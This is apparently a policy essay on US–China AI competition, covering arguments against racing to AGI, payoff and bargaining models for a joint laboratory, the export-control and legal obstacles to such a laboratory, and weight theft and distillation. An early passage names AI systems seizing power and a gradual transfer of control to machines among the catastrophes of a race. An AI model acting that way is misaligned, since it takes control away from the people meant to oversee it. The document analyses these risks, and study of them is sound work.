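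A more careful version of the case appears in the work of two of its critics, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. Racing makes sense, they write, if four things are true:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate everybody else.
- It matters greatly for a country's security who gets that advantage.
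- Some other country is racing too, or probably will.

Supporters add that AGI should come soon because it would bring huge benefits. They also argue that safety researchers need strong models, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI down would also slow safety research. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a small lead might quickly grow into a large one.

### The reply in *Against racing to AGI*

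Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first grant most of this, but argue that the winner would suffer too. They list five possible catastrophes: AI systems that seize power, people who use obedient AI to do so, a preventive war, a chain of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of control to machines because everyone who refuses loses out to competitors. Getting AI to do what its developers intend (*alignment*) directly addresses only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, agreements and institutions, which take more time than a race allows.

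Governments might also worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. It might help one side locate the other's missile submarines or attack its command posts with swarms of drones. Leaders who fear losing their weapons in a first strike would have to act faster and on weaker warnings.

Speed hurts technical safety work as well. If new models replace old ones twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each. Many of their methods work by showing that a system is too dangerous to train further or release, which is of little use if nobody is willing to stop.

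Perhaps no single advance in AI gives a country a decisive advantage, and it would need to be many steps ahead of its rivals. Such a lead is hard to keep when a rival can steal the model weights, train on the leader's outputs or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion might produce the lead, but it would also raise the chance that no human controls the resulting AI.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also doubts the winner-takes-all premise, because AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable. Among users of the programming tool Cursor, the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025. But this is only weak evidence about military power, and people who expect a decisive advantage expect it to come from much stronger systems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, estimates a more than 50% chance that a country that developed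 superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their argument in four payoff tables. Only the order of the numbers matters, and the numbers are the same for both countries:

| Outcome for one country | Racers' view | After adding the dangers | After doubting the prize | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the other does not | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
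| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the racers' view, this is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3 by holding back. Counting the dangers of the race lowers the 2 to 1, but racing is still each country's best move, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the other races. A government can therefore agree with every warning about the race and keep racing. It has a reason to stop only if it doubts that winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint.

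The final column is a *stag hunt*. Two hunters do best by hunting the stag together, but one who hunts it alone gets nothing, so each has to trust the other to turn up. Each country now does best to hold back if the other does, though it still does best to race if the other races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. They also mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If having both countries race were worse for a country than losing, it would do better to hold back even when the other raced.

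The 5 in that column depends on cooperation working, and they explicitly leave open how likely that is. Most of the cooperation they have in mind is safety rules, verification and joint safety research. A reader could accept all of it and still see no need for the two countries to build a model together.

### A small bargaining model

A government may accept a joint laboratory on some terms and refuse it on others. A payoff table with a single fixed value for cooperation can't represent this. A simple model shows how much room there is for a deal, though its numbers are illustrative and not estimates.

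Winning alone is worth 1 to a country. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe, which would hit both. Each government has its own estimate, *p*, of its chance of winning if no catastrophe happens first. A joint project would give it a share, *s*, of the same benefits. The chance of catastrophe is *dR* in a race and *dJ* in a joint project. A government joins if

s(1 − dJ) > p(1 − dR)

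so it will accept nothing below p(1 − dR)/(1 − dJ). The two shares can't add up to more than 1. Suppose the United States puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while China puts its own at 0.4.

| | Lower danger | Higher danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in a race (dR) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chance of catastrophe in a joint project (dJ) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Smallest share for the United States | 0.76 | 0.62 |
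| Smallest share for China | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 1.14 | 0.93 |

At the lower level of danger, no division of the benefits satisfies both governments, even though both believe that the joint project would halve the chance of catastrophe. At the higher level, a deal is possible, with 0.07 left over to negotiate.

The equal split that Goldstein and Salib propose would fail in either case, because the United States would want more than half. Even at the higher level of danger, it would accept equal terms only if it put its chance of winning the race below 0.64. At the lower level, the threshold is 0.53, which is close to the even odds that their argument requires.

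Goldstein and Salib could reasonably object that the benefits are not a fixed sum, since a new medicine can cure people in both countries. If both governments cared only about their own gains, and the joint project produced 14% more than a lone winner could capture, the lower-danger case would also reach the point where a deal becomes worthwhile. A laboratory with the best engineers of both countries might produce that much more.

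### When both sides expect to win

The two estimates in the example add up to 1.2, although only one country can win. If they added up to 1, a deal would exist whenever the joint project was even slightly safer.

Fearon (1995) found the same pattern in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, his study of why states fight. War is destructive, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He imagines two players who can divide $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, and any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 is better for both. If each is certain of victory, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. In an AI race, the extra danger of catastrophe corresponds to the $20 each player pays to fight.

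Fearon argues that rational governments don't correct such a mistake by talking because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misrepresent them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that AI makes this worse, since satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what the models inside can do. It predicts that the problem will grow as companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. A government could settle the matter by showing the other side its strongest model, but that would give away part of its lead.

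It isn't clear that the two governments are too optimistic. Chris McGuire said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which suggests they might be. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories talk openly about their lack of compute, and that some have said they may never catch the Americans. If Beijing agrees with them, its estimate may be well below 0.4.

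But a country can also gain by publicizing its weakness. The same newspaper describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing presents itself as behind and obtains easier terms, as many in Washington now believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. The laboratory heads also have a reason to complain about chips, since doing so may bring them state support.

### When they see different dangers

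The example so far assumes that both governments agree on the risks, but they may not. Suppose the United States believes the higher figures for danger and China believes the lower ones. Their minimum shares are then 0.62 and 0.38, which add up to very slightly more than 1. If the beliefs are reversed, the sum is 1.07. Persuading the American government of the danger lowers the total by 0.14, while persuading the Chinese government lowers it by only 0.07, because the United States expects to win and so has more to give up.

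Much of the American debate is about whether Beijing takes AI risk seriously. In this model, it matters more whether Washington does.

A government may also doubt that the joint project is safer. A single laboratory could spread dangerous abilities to more people, or leave both countries with the same flaw in all their systems. If the joint project is no safer, so that *dJ* is at least as high as *dR*, a deal is possible only if the two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 1.

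### When the weaker side catches up

Suppose the two countries reach a deal at the higher level of danger, giving the United States a share of 0.66 and China 0.34. After a few years, Chinese engineers know what their American colleagues know, and each government puts its chance of winning a new race at 0.5. The smallest share China would accept has risen to 0.39, and the American minimum has fallen to the same level. Because China receives only 0.34, it can credibly threaten to leave. If the two renegotiate and split the difference again, each gets half.

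Half of a joint project is worth 0.45 to the United States, less than the 0.56 that racing was worth at the start. A government that foresees this refuses the joint project at the start, even though it believes that racing triples the chance of catastrophe and there was a division that both countries preferred to racing.

Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. Both sides can see a better bargain, but at least one would later have a reason to break it. He explains preventive war the same way. A rising state would promise concessions to avoid an attack while it is weak, but no one can hold it to the promise once it is strong. Similarly, China could promise not to use what it learned in a joint laboratory, but the United States would have no way to take the knowledge back if China broke that promise.

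China would have a similar worry about the United States, which could leave the project with Chinese researchers' ideas and still have most of the world's chips. If one member gained a decisive advantage, no other country could punish it for breaking an agreement, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out.

A deal over world dominance may fail because the governments can't commit to it, rather than because dominance can't be divided. Fearon doubts that any stakes are truly indivisible, because states can make side payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that supposedly indivisible stakes are themselves commitment problems. Two governments could in principle toss a coin for dominance, but the loser would have to accept the result while it still had the means to fight.

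The example exaggerates the appeal of refusing. China may catch up anyway, through its own research or by copying, in which case the American chance of winning alone was below 0.8 from the start. Renegotiation might also come late, after the United States had enjoyed its larger share for years. If China were advancing faster, the joint project would therefore be more acceptable to Washington, as long as American officials noticed China's progress in time.

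### Trust and relative gains in China

Xiao Qian is deputy director of a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing and doesn't speak for the government. According to Xiao's *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), many people in China see the American-led rules and alliances on AI as an exclusive club, and suspect that the talk of security hides an intention to contain China's development. Each side therefore first asks whether a proposal would help the other.

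Political scientists call this a concern for *relative gains*, and it weakens the objection that a joint project makes everyone richer. Suppose each government counts a quarter of the other's gain as its own loss. Joining is then worth (s − 0.25(1 − s))(1 − dJ), and racing is worth (p − 0.25(1 − p))(1 − dR). At the higher level of danger, the minimum shares the two governments would accept rise to 0.67 and 0.36. These add up to 1.02, so no split satisfies both. A government with these preferences would rather have a catastrophe that hits both countries than a clear victory for its rival. Few officials would say so, but Bessent's "biggest risk" was China getting ahead, which is a fear of losing rather than of an accident.

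Xiao also writes that Western security policy treats rules and transparency as ways to build trust step by step, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for cooperation. Without that trust, China tends to see binding arrangements on sensitive technology as not worth the risk. On this view, the laboratory that Goldstein and Salib offer as a solution to distrust would itself require trust first. Xiao thinks strategic trust on AI is unrealistic for now and recommends exchanging information about accidents, agreeing on basic safety principles and keeping channels open in a crisis. The two governments have since agreed on some of these measures.

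Self-reliance is the obvious alternative for a country that doesn't trust its partner. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build up its own production. If he is right, China is accepting weaker computing power now to gain independence later, and would be unlikely to agree to rely on a shared laboratory. But he was defending American chip policy at the time, and orders might also be low because of price or licensing.

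Washington values independence no less. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead, according to VOA.

China may also be more interested in applying AI than in building AGI, as Chan's testimony to Congress suggests. Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times much the same. Remler didn't believe it. He thinks China is behind because it lacks compute, not because it chose a different strategy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said some in Washington suspect that the talk of applications might be cover for an AGI programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere", though the newspaper found that most insiders take Beijing's guidance to its companies at face value.

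If China isn't racing for AGI, the fourth assumption behind the American race is false. Much of the case for a joint laboratory fails too, because the United States could slow down by itself if no rival were racing it.

### How seriously does each government take the danger?

Critics who think Beijing's concern about safety is tactical cite the 2024 talks in Geneva. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of expert comments from June 2026, reports the broader criticism that Beijing has a long history of evasion in arms control and military-to-military talks, and would use a safety dialogue to complain about chips.

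Sullivan gave a less damning explanation of Geneva. He said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap, and that they found loss of control abstract because it didn't match how they expected to use AI. A delegation that feels this way will behave much like one that is pretending.

Better evidence of real concern comes from 2026, when Chinese officials asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos and didn't get it. One contributor to ChinaFile writes that the thought of such a tool being used against China probably worries its leaders deeply, and describes a new urgency to develop comparable offensive tools. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, expects the winners to be those who first use AI agents and computing power to build new systems for attack and defence. So the fear is probably genuine, but it pushes China towards racing as well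 as towards talks.

The Chinese government has issued dozens of regulatory documents on AI, but they are weaker evidence of concern about safety than their number suggests. Another contributor observes that those on generative AI deal mainly with controlling information and regulating the market, and mostly don't anticipate the technology's longer-term effects. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted a law that would make developers liable for inadequate safety testing and protect employees who report dangers, but the state may never adopt it.

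Beijing's acceptance of the dialogue and the warning channel in September is perhaps more telling, because the published AI passages contain no promise on chips, Beijing's main concern in Geneva. But talking requires Beijing to give up almost nothing, so it could have signed for either sincere or tactical reasons. A commitment that slowed a leading Chinese developer would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, but there is no sign of one in the public record of the talks.

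The American record is no more consistent. The Trump administration at first opposed restrictions on leading laboratories. According to ChinaFile, some members of the administration began to favour a little regulation after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and an executive order introduced 30 days of government oversight before a model's release, though companies' participation is voluntary. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent said in his November speech that the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as the technology advanced. In May, however, he had told CNBC that the government did not want to "stifle innovation".

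Both governments seem most worried about cyberattacks and about powerful models in the hands of criminals or terrorists. In May, Bessent said the purpose of the talks was to keep such models away from non-state actors. That fear is a good reason to exchange warnings and compare safeguards, but a poor one to found a joint laboratory, because each extra government, site and group of engineers with access to the weights adds another way for the weights to leak. In the model, growing alarm about misuse raises both *dJ* and *dR*, so it may leave the two countries no closer to a deal.

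## Which laws would keep American and Chinese researchers from working on the same model?

American and Chinese researchers who wanted to train a model together would face rules on chips, software, staff, money and data. Nearly all of these rules leave the decision to an official, and no law in either country explicitly bans such joint work.

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company set up a laboratory like the one Goldstein and Salib propose. It has 100 engineers from each country and is meant to start training a frontier model on the day it opens. Neither government has said how it would treat such a project, so the answers in the last column are inferences from recent decisions.

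| What the laboratory needs | Main rule | Who can permit it | Likely now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top chips in China | US chip controls | US Commerce Department | No, except for chips up to Nvidia's H200 |
| A large cluster in a third country | US remote-access rule of November 2026 | Commerce Department | Probably not |
| American training code and methods | US deemed-export rule | Commerce Department | Often needs no licence, but Commerce can demand one |
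| An American frontier model to start from | Letters to individual companies | Commerce Department | Probably not for Chinese staff |
| A jointly owned company | US investment rules | Treasury; the president | No |
| Chinese engineers in the United States | US visa law | State Department | For some |
| Unpublished Chinese methods | China's technology-export catalogue | Chinese commerce authorities | Unclear |
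| Chinese data | China's data laws | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes for ordinary text, doubtful for sensitive data |
| Chinese engineers abroad | Secrecy law and informal travel limits | Employers and state authorities | Unclear |

### Chips

Which chip controls apply depends on where the laboratory is. Before November 2026, US controls already restricted the export of advanced chips to China and to companies headquartered there. Those companies could still rent time on the same chips in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, and many did so in Southeast Asia.

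The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, released a rule against this on 16 November that took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

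This is tiny for a frontier laboratory. If 750 H100s ran all year at 40% of their rated speed, they would do about 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. They would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which an earlier US rule would have begun to control a model's weights.

The laboratory could not avoid the limit by spreading its chips over several sites, because the bureau adds up data centres that share their work. It could not take over an existing cluster either, because chips already installed abroad need a new authorisation if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that American cloud companies get no exception for the data centres they run abroad.

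Keeping the Chinese engineers away from the machines would not remove the need for a licence either. The rule also requires one when remote access is used to train or supply models for Chinese entities, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. If the American staff trained the model in Norway and then sent the Chinese partner a copy, somebody would still have to apply for a licence.

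Export controls also restrict the supply of chips to some neutral sites. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of China's new AI organisation, so the rule would also make it harder for that organisation to build a large laboratory in either country.

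An international organisation based in Geneva might argue that it is not a Chinese company and has no Chinese parent. This argument could work while the model stays inside the organisation. It would fail once a Chinese developer received the model or used the cluster, because the rule also covers indirect access "to or for" Chinese companies.

A site in the United States would avoid the new data-centre rule, because the chips would never leave the country. But Beijing would have to accept American jurisdiction over every machine.

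The bureau will judge applications case by case, which is more generous than presuming refusal, but its announcement gives less reason for hope. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from evading existing limits. A joint laboratory would therefore need an exception to a rule that Bessent's own department helped write, even though he leads the AI dialogue with China.

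The rule may be open to a legal challenge. The bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a Remote Access Security Act to extend its powers, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether the bureau can impose all of the new rule without that act. The bureau claims that its October 2023 rule already banned much of the rental business. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks that claim, since the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing power. A laboratory that relied on winning a challenge in court would risk its entire supply of chips.

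### Code, methods and weights

In a California office, the main American rule is the deemed export rule, which covers controlled technology and source code. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under this rule, so a Chinese engineer with a green card can see material that a colleague on a work visa may not be allowed to see.

The Commerce Department's list of controlled technologies, which need a licence, covers the design of advanced chips but has no general entry for methods of training language models. So an American engineer can usually explain a training program to a Chinese colleague without asking for permission, and American AI companies employ many Chinese citizens.

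The November rule even removed a restriction on model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration had added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and models. The Trump administration never enforced that system and has now formally repealed it, including the entry for weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). As of early December 2026, model weights therefore have no entry of their own.

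The choice of Chinese partner could bring the licence requirement back. The Commerce Department's *Entity List* names foreign organisations to which Americans need a licence to send even technology that is otherwise free to export. The department added Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later. If either were the laboratory's Chinese partner, Americans would need a licence to send it almost anything unpublished.

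The regulations don't apply to published material, including open-weight models. They also exempt the results of *fundamental research*, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics that scientists ordinarily publish and share, and haven't agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. A safety laboratory that publishes its findings could do much of its work under this exemption, but a model-building laboratory could not, because it would keep its weights and best methods secret. It could qualify by publishing everything, but then anyone in the world could have its model. Neither exemption covers chips or secret material that a company brings in.

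### When Washington closed two models to foreigners

The engineers might want to improve an existing American model instead of training one from scratch, or at least use one to write their code. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could block either use within a day.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). An online service typically knows a customer's email and internet address but not their nationality. The R Street Institute, which opposed the order, says no company can "geofence" a foreign-born engineer in its San Francisco office.

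This order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said in a statement summarised by MLex (2026) that the government had learned of a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The order was therefore prompted by a flaw in the product, although it applied to people based on their nationality.

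The Commerce Department began to ease the controls two weeks later. In a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Fable 5 returned to the public, but Mythos 5 was cleared at first only for organisations in the United States.

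The government did not publish its legal reasoning. It most likely used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. Lawfare considers this legal basis at least plausible on its face. Just Security notes that the power behind such letters covers activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, and that the department has often applied it to chip exports to China.

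The letter's weak point is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer who asks Mythos a question sees the answer but not the weights. The Harvard Law Review observes that the letter targeted the models themselves and didn't name any controlled technology in their answers. It adds that the bureau has previously said that merely being able to obtain something does not count as its release. The department could have put the models on the control list instead of sending a letter. Five months later it removed the entry for weights from that list, so the next order would probably have to be another letter.

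For the laboratory, such a letter would be worse than a fixed ban. According to National Law Review, an order of this kind also covers software that passes requests to the model automatically. The Chinese engineers could therefore lose their coding tools in the middle of a training run, and the laboratory might have to switch the tools off for the Americans too. However, the list attached to the June letter already provides a way to exempt an organisation together with its foreign staff. If a president wanted a joint laboratory, the department could add it to the list.

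### Visas, money and the science agreement

Chinese engineers need visas to work at an American site. A 2020 proclamation by Trump bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. This affects graduates of several strong technical universities. The proclamation doesn't cover ordinary work visas, but employers must certify on the application whether the job requires an export licence. Consular officers can also refuse a visa to anyone they suspect of coming to export technology illegally.

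The US–China science and technology agreement would not help much. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979, and in December 2024 the two governments amended it and extended it for five years from August 2024. According to the State Department, the amended agreement covers only basic research between government bodies and does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which Washington considers to include AI. The agreement exempts nobody from export controls. It doesn't prohibit a private laboratory either, so it mainly affects officials, who need another legal basis to cooperate on frontier AI.

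The joint company itself would face the clearest prohibition. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese AI developers, and from joint ventures with Chinese partners, if the venture intends to train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Frontier models take far more than that. Congress gave these rules a statutory basis in December 2025. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, can exempt a transaction in the national interest. A committee of US agencies also reviews Chinese investments in American technology companies, and the president can block them.

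Both sets of rules would apply to the merger Goldstein and Salib propose. A government-funded laboratory with no shareholders might avoid them, which is a practical reason to prefer a public institution.

### The Chinese rules

China's Export Control Law of 2020 has its own version of the deemed export rule. It applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation gives controlled items, including technical data, to foreigners, even if nothing crosses a border. Since 2020, a separate catalogue of export-restricted technologies has included personalised recommendation algorithms, speech synthesis and some interactive AI interfaces. The catalogue does not list the training of large language models, so whether it is covered depends largely on how officials read the broader entries.

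To export a restricted technology, the Chinese partner needs a letter of intent from the commerce authorities before it starts substantive negotiations, and a licence after it signs the contract. The laboratory's founders might therefore need the Chinese government's approval before they could discuss details with each other. Moving the company abroad may not exempt it from these rules. In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced a review of whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, complied with China's rules on technology exports and foreign investment.

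China has many data laws, but they should allow most text on the public internet to be sent abroad. Since March 2024, companies have been free to export data from academic cooperation and trade if it contains no personal information and no "important data", meaning information that could endanger national security or the economy. Exporting important data, or personal information on more than a million people, requires a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration. The United States similarly limits giving China bulk health, genetic and other sensitive personal data, so medical records would be hard to share in either direction.

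The laboratory cannot apply for a licence exempting it from China's secrecy and intelligence laws. Under the State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, people who handle classified information need approval to travel abroad, which could exclude engineers who have worked on government projects. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. American officials can cite it when they refuse Chinese staff access to a secret model, however honest those staff are. Chinese officials could reasonably worry about American law too, since US surveillance law can compel American communications and cloud companies to hand over foreigners' messages. Americans posted to China would also be subject to a counter-espionage law that, since 2023, has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase with no clear limit.

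The travel restrictions on AI staff are the least clearly defined. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that the United States would detain them as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and brief the authorities on their return. These restrictions don't seem to be based on a published rule, so the laboratory's Chinese engineers would have no formal way to apply for permission or appeal a refusal. Their employer would probably have to ask officials informally whether they could travel.

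### What a president could waive

The US executive branch could remove most of the American obstacles by itself. The Commerce Department can grant licences, change its list and write exceptions. The president can revoke the 2020 visa proclamation, and the Treasury secretary can exempt an investment.

The US executive branch has already relaxed export controls as part of a deal with China. After trade talks, the administration suspended for one year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed entities (K&L Gates, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2025). The June order on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days.

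Congress would have to make fewer of the changes, but it controls the budget. It would have to appropriate money for a public laboratory, and two thirds of the Senate would have to approve a formal treaty. Only Congress can repeal the statute on outbound investment or lift the ban on NASA's bilateral work with China. It has also barred Chinese citizens from the non-public parts of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the Energy Department grants a waiver, which makes some of the government's most secure computing sites a poor choice for joint research. Congress could also take away the executive's discretion, and it would have a reason to try if a president offered China frontier chips.

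Under a 1945 law, the president could grant a treaty organisation that the United States had joined immunity from many lawsuits and from searches, along with tax advantages, and its staff would receive a special class of visa. None of this would lift export controls. The ITER agreement, which both countries have joined, expressly provides that no member has to transfer technology contrary to its own export laws. But the Commerce Department already has a licence exception for the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspection work, and it could write one for an AI laboratory. China would have to make matching exceptions, which its leaders could probably do quickly because no independent legislature or court could block them.

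Law alone therefore explains little of why the two governments have no joint laboratory. If both leaders wanted one, their officials could remove most of the legal obstacles in a few months. The law does much more to deter companies and universities, which cannot change the rules and may face severe penalties if they misread them. A company lawyer who isn't sure whether a Chinese colleague's access counts as an export will advise against it, even where a court might have allowed it.

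Washington can waive the rules by letter, but it can withdraw the waiver the same way, and the Chinese side would know this when it decided whether to send its best engineers. Only a statute or a treaty with its own exemptions would give them much protection, and those are the hardest to get.

### Are the controls worth what they cost?

The case for the controls rests on compute, where the American lead is largest. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect that lead and that the most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Chinese laboratory heads' complaints about their shortage of chips lend this view some support. Bessent's argument that Beijing comes to the table because of the American lead would apply to chips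 as well.

Controls on people are harder to defend than controls on chips. A regulator can count chips and trace at least some of them, but engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. The June order cut off Americans along with foreigners for over two weeks because the company could not tell them apart. Chip controls also have a drawback, since they push China to build its own supply, which would reduce its need for a joint laboratory.

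The existing rules would restrict a safety laboratory much less. It could rent 700 H100s in Switzerland and let Chinese companies use them without reaching the November threshold, though an older rule would limit those companies to half of the data centre's computing power. That is enough hardware to test open-weight models and study how they work. If the laboratory published its results and avoided partners on the Entity List, it might need no American licence for most of its work. But it could not count on access to the strongest closed models, because Washington can still withhold them from foreigners by sending the developer a letter.

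## Could members stop each other from copying the models or running a secret project?

The members of a joint laboratory could do little to stop each other from taking home what they learned there. They would have a better chance of detecting a secret parallel project, at least a large one. Copying mainly worries the United States, because it is ahead and would bring more worth copying. Either country could run a secret project by keeping its best engineers and chips at home and sending the laboratory the rest.

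### What a member could take home

Model weights are the easiest thing to guard, since a laboratory can keep them on a few machines and record who uses them. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. A joint laboratory would have to get that help from the same governments its members suspect. If each country gets its own copy, as Goldstein and Salib propose, neither has to steal the weights, but each has to trust the other to keep them from criminals and third states. Splitting the weights among the members would protect the model, but it wouldn't protect the knowledge of how to train another one.

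That knowledge is much harder to guard. An engineer who has worked on a model for a year knows which designs failed, which data helped and how to keep thousands of chips working together. She has to learn these things to do useful work. A contract can forbid her to use them in a national project when she goes home, but it would be hard to prove that a later model depended on something she remembered. Stolen documents at least leave evidence. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

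A single discovery can greatly reduce the computation needed to train AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. That is about the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute in Epoch AI's figures. If a joint laboratory made another discovery of that size, Chinese developers could use it at home to train models that had previously required as much compute as the United States has. The United States would have the discovery too and would still lead, but its chip controls would no longer keep China from reaching that level of capability.

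MAGIC would limit what one person can take by compartmentalizing the work, but somebody would still have to understand the whole project. In 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge budget to build a frontier model. A joint laboratory would want many of them, and they would be the hardest to restrict to one part of the work.

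Distillation requires only the model's answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained an Alibaba model further on these examples. The researchers published the work themselves and warned that developers who rely too much on distillation may come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

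### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had distilled their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and blamed Chinese laboratories. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries.

The US government took up the accusation in a White House memo in April and raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, jointly warned that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the international name of Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, since at least late 2024. MeriTalk lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction,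 according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

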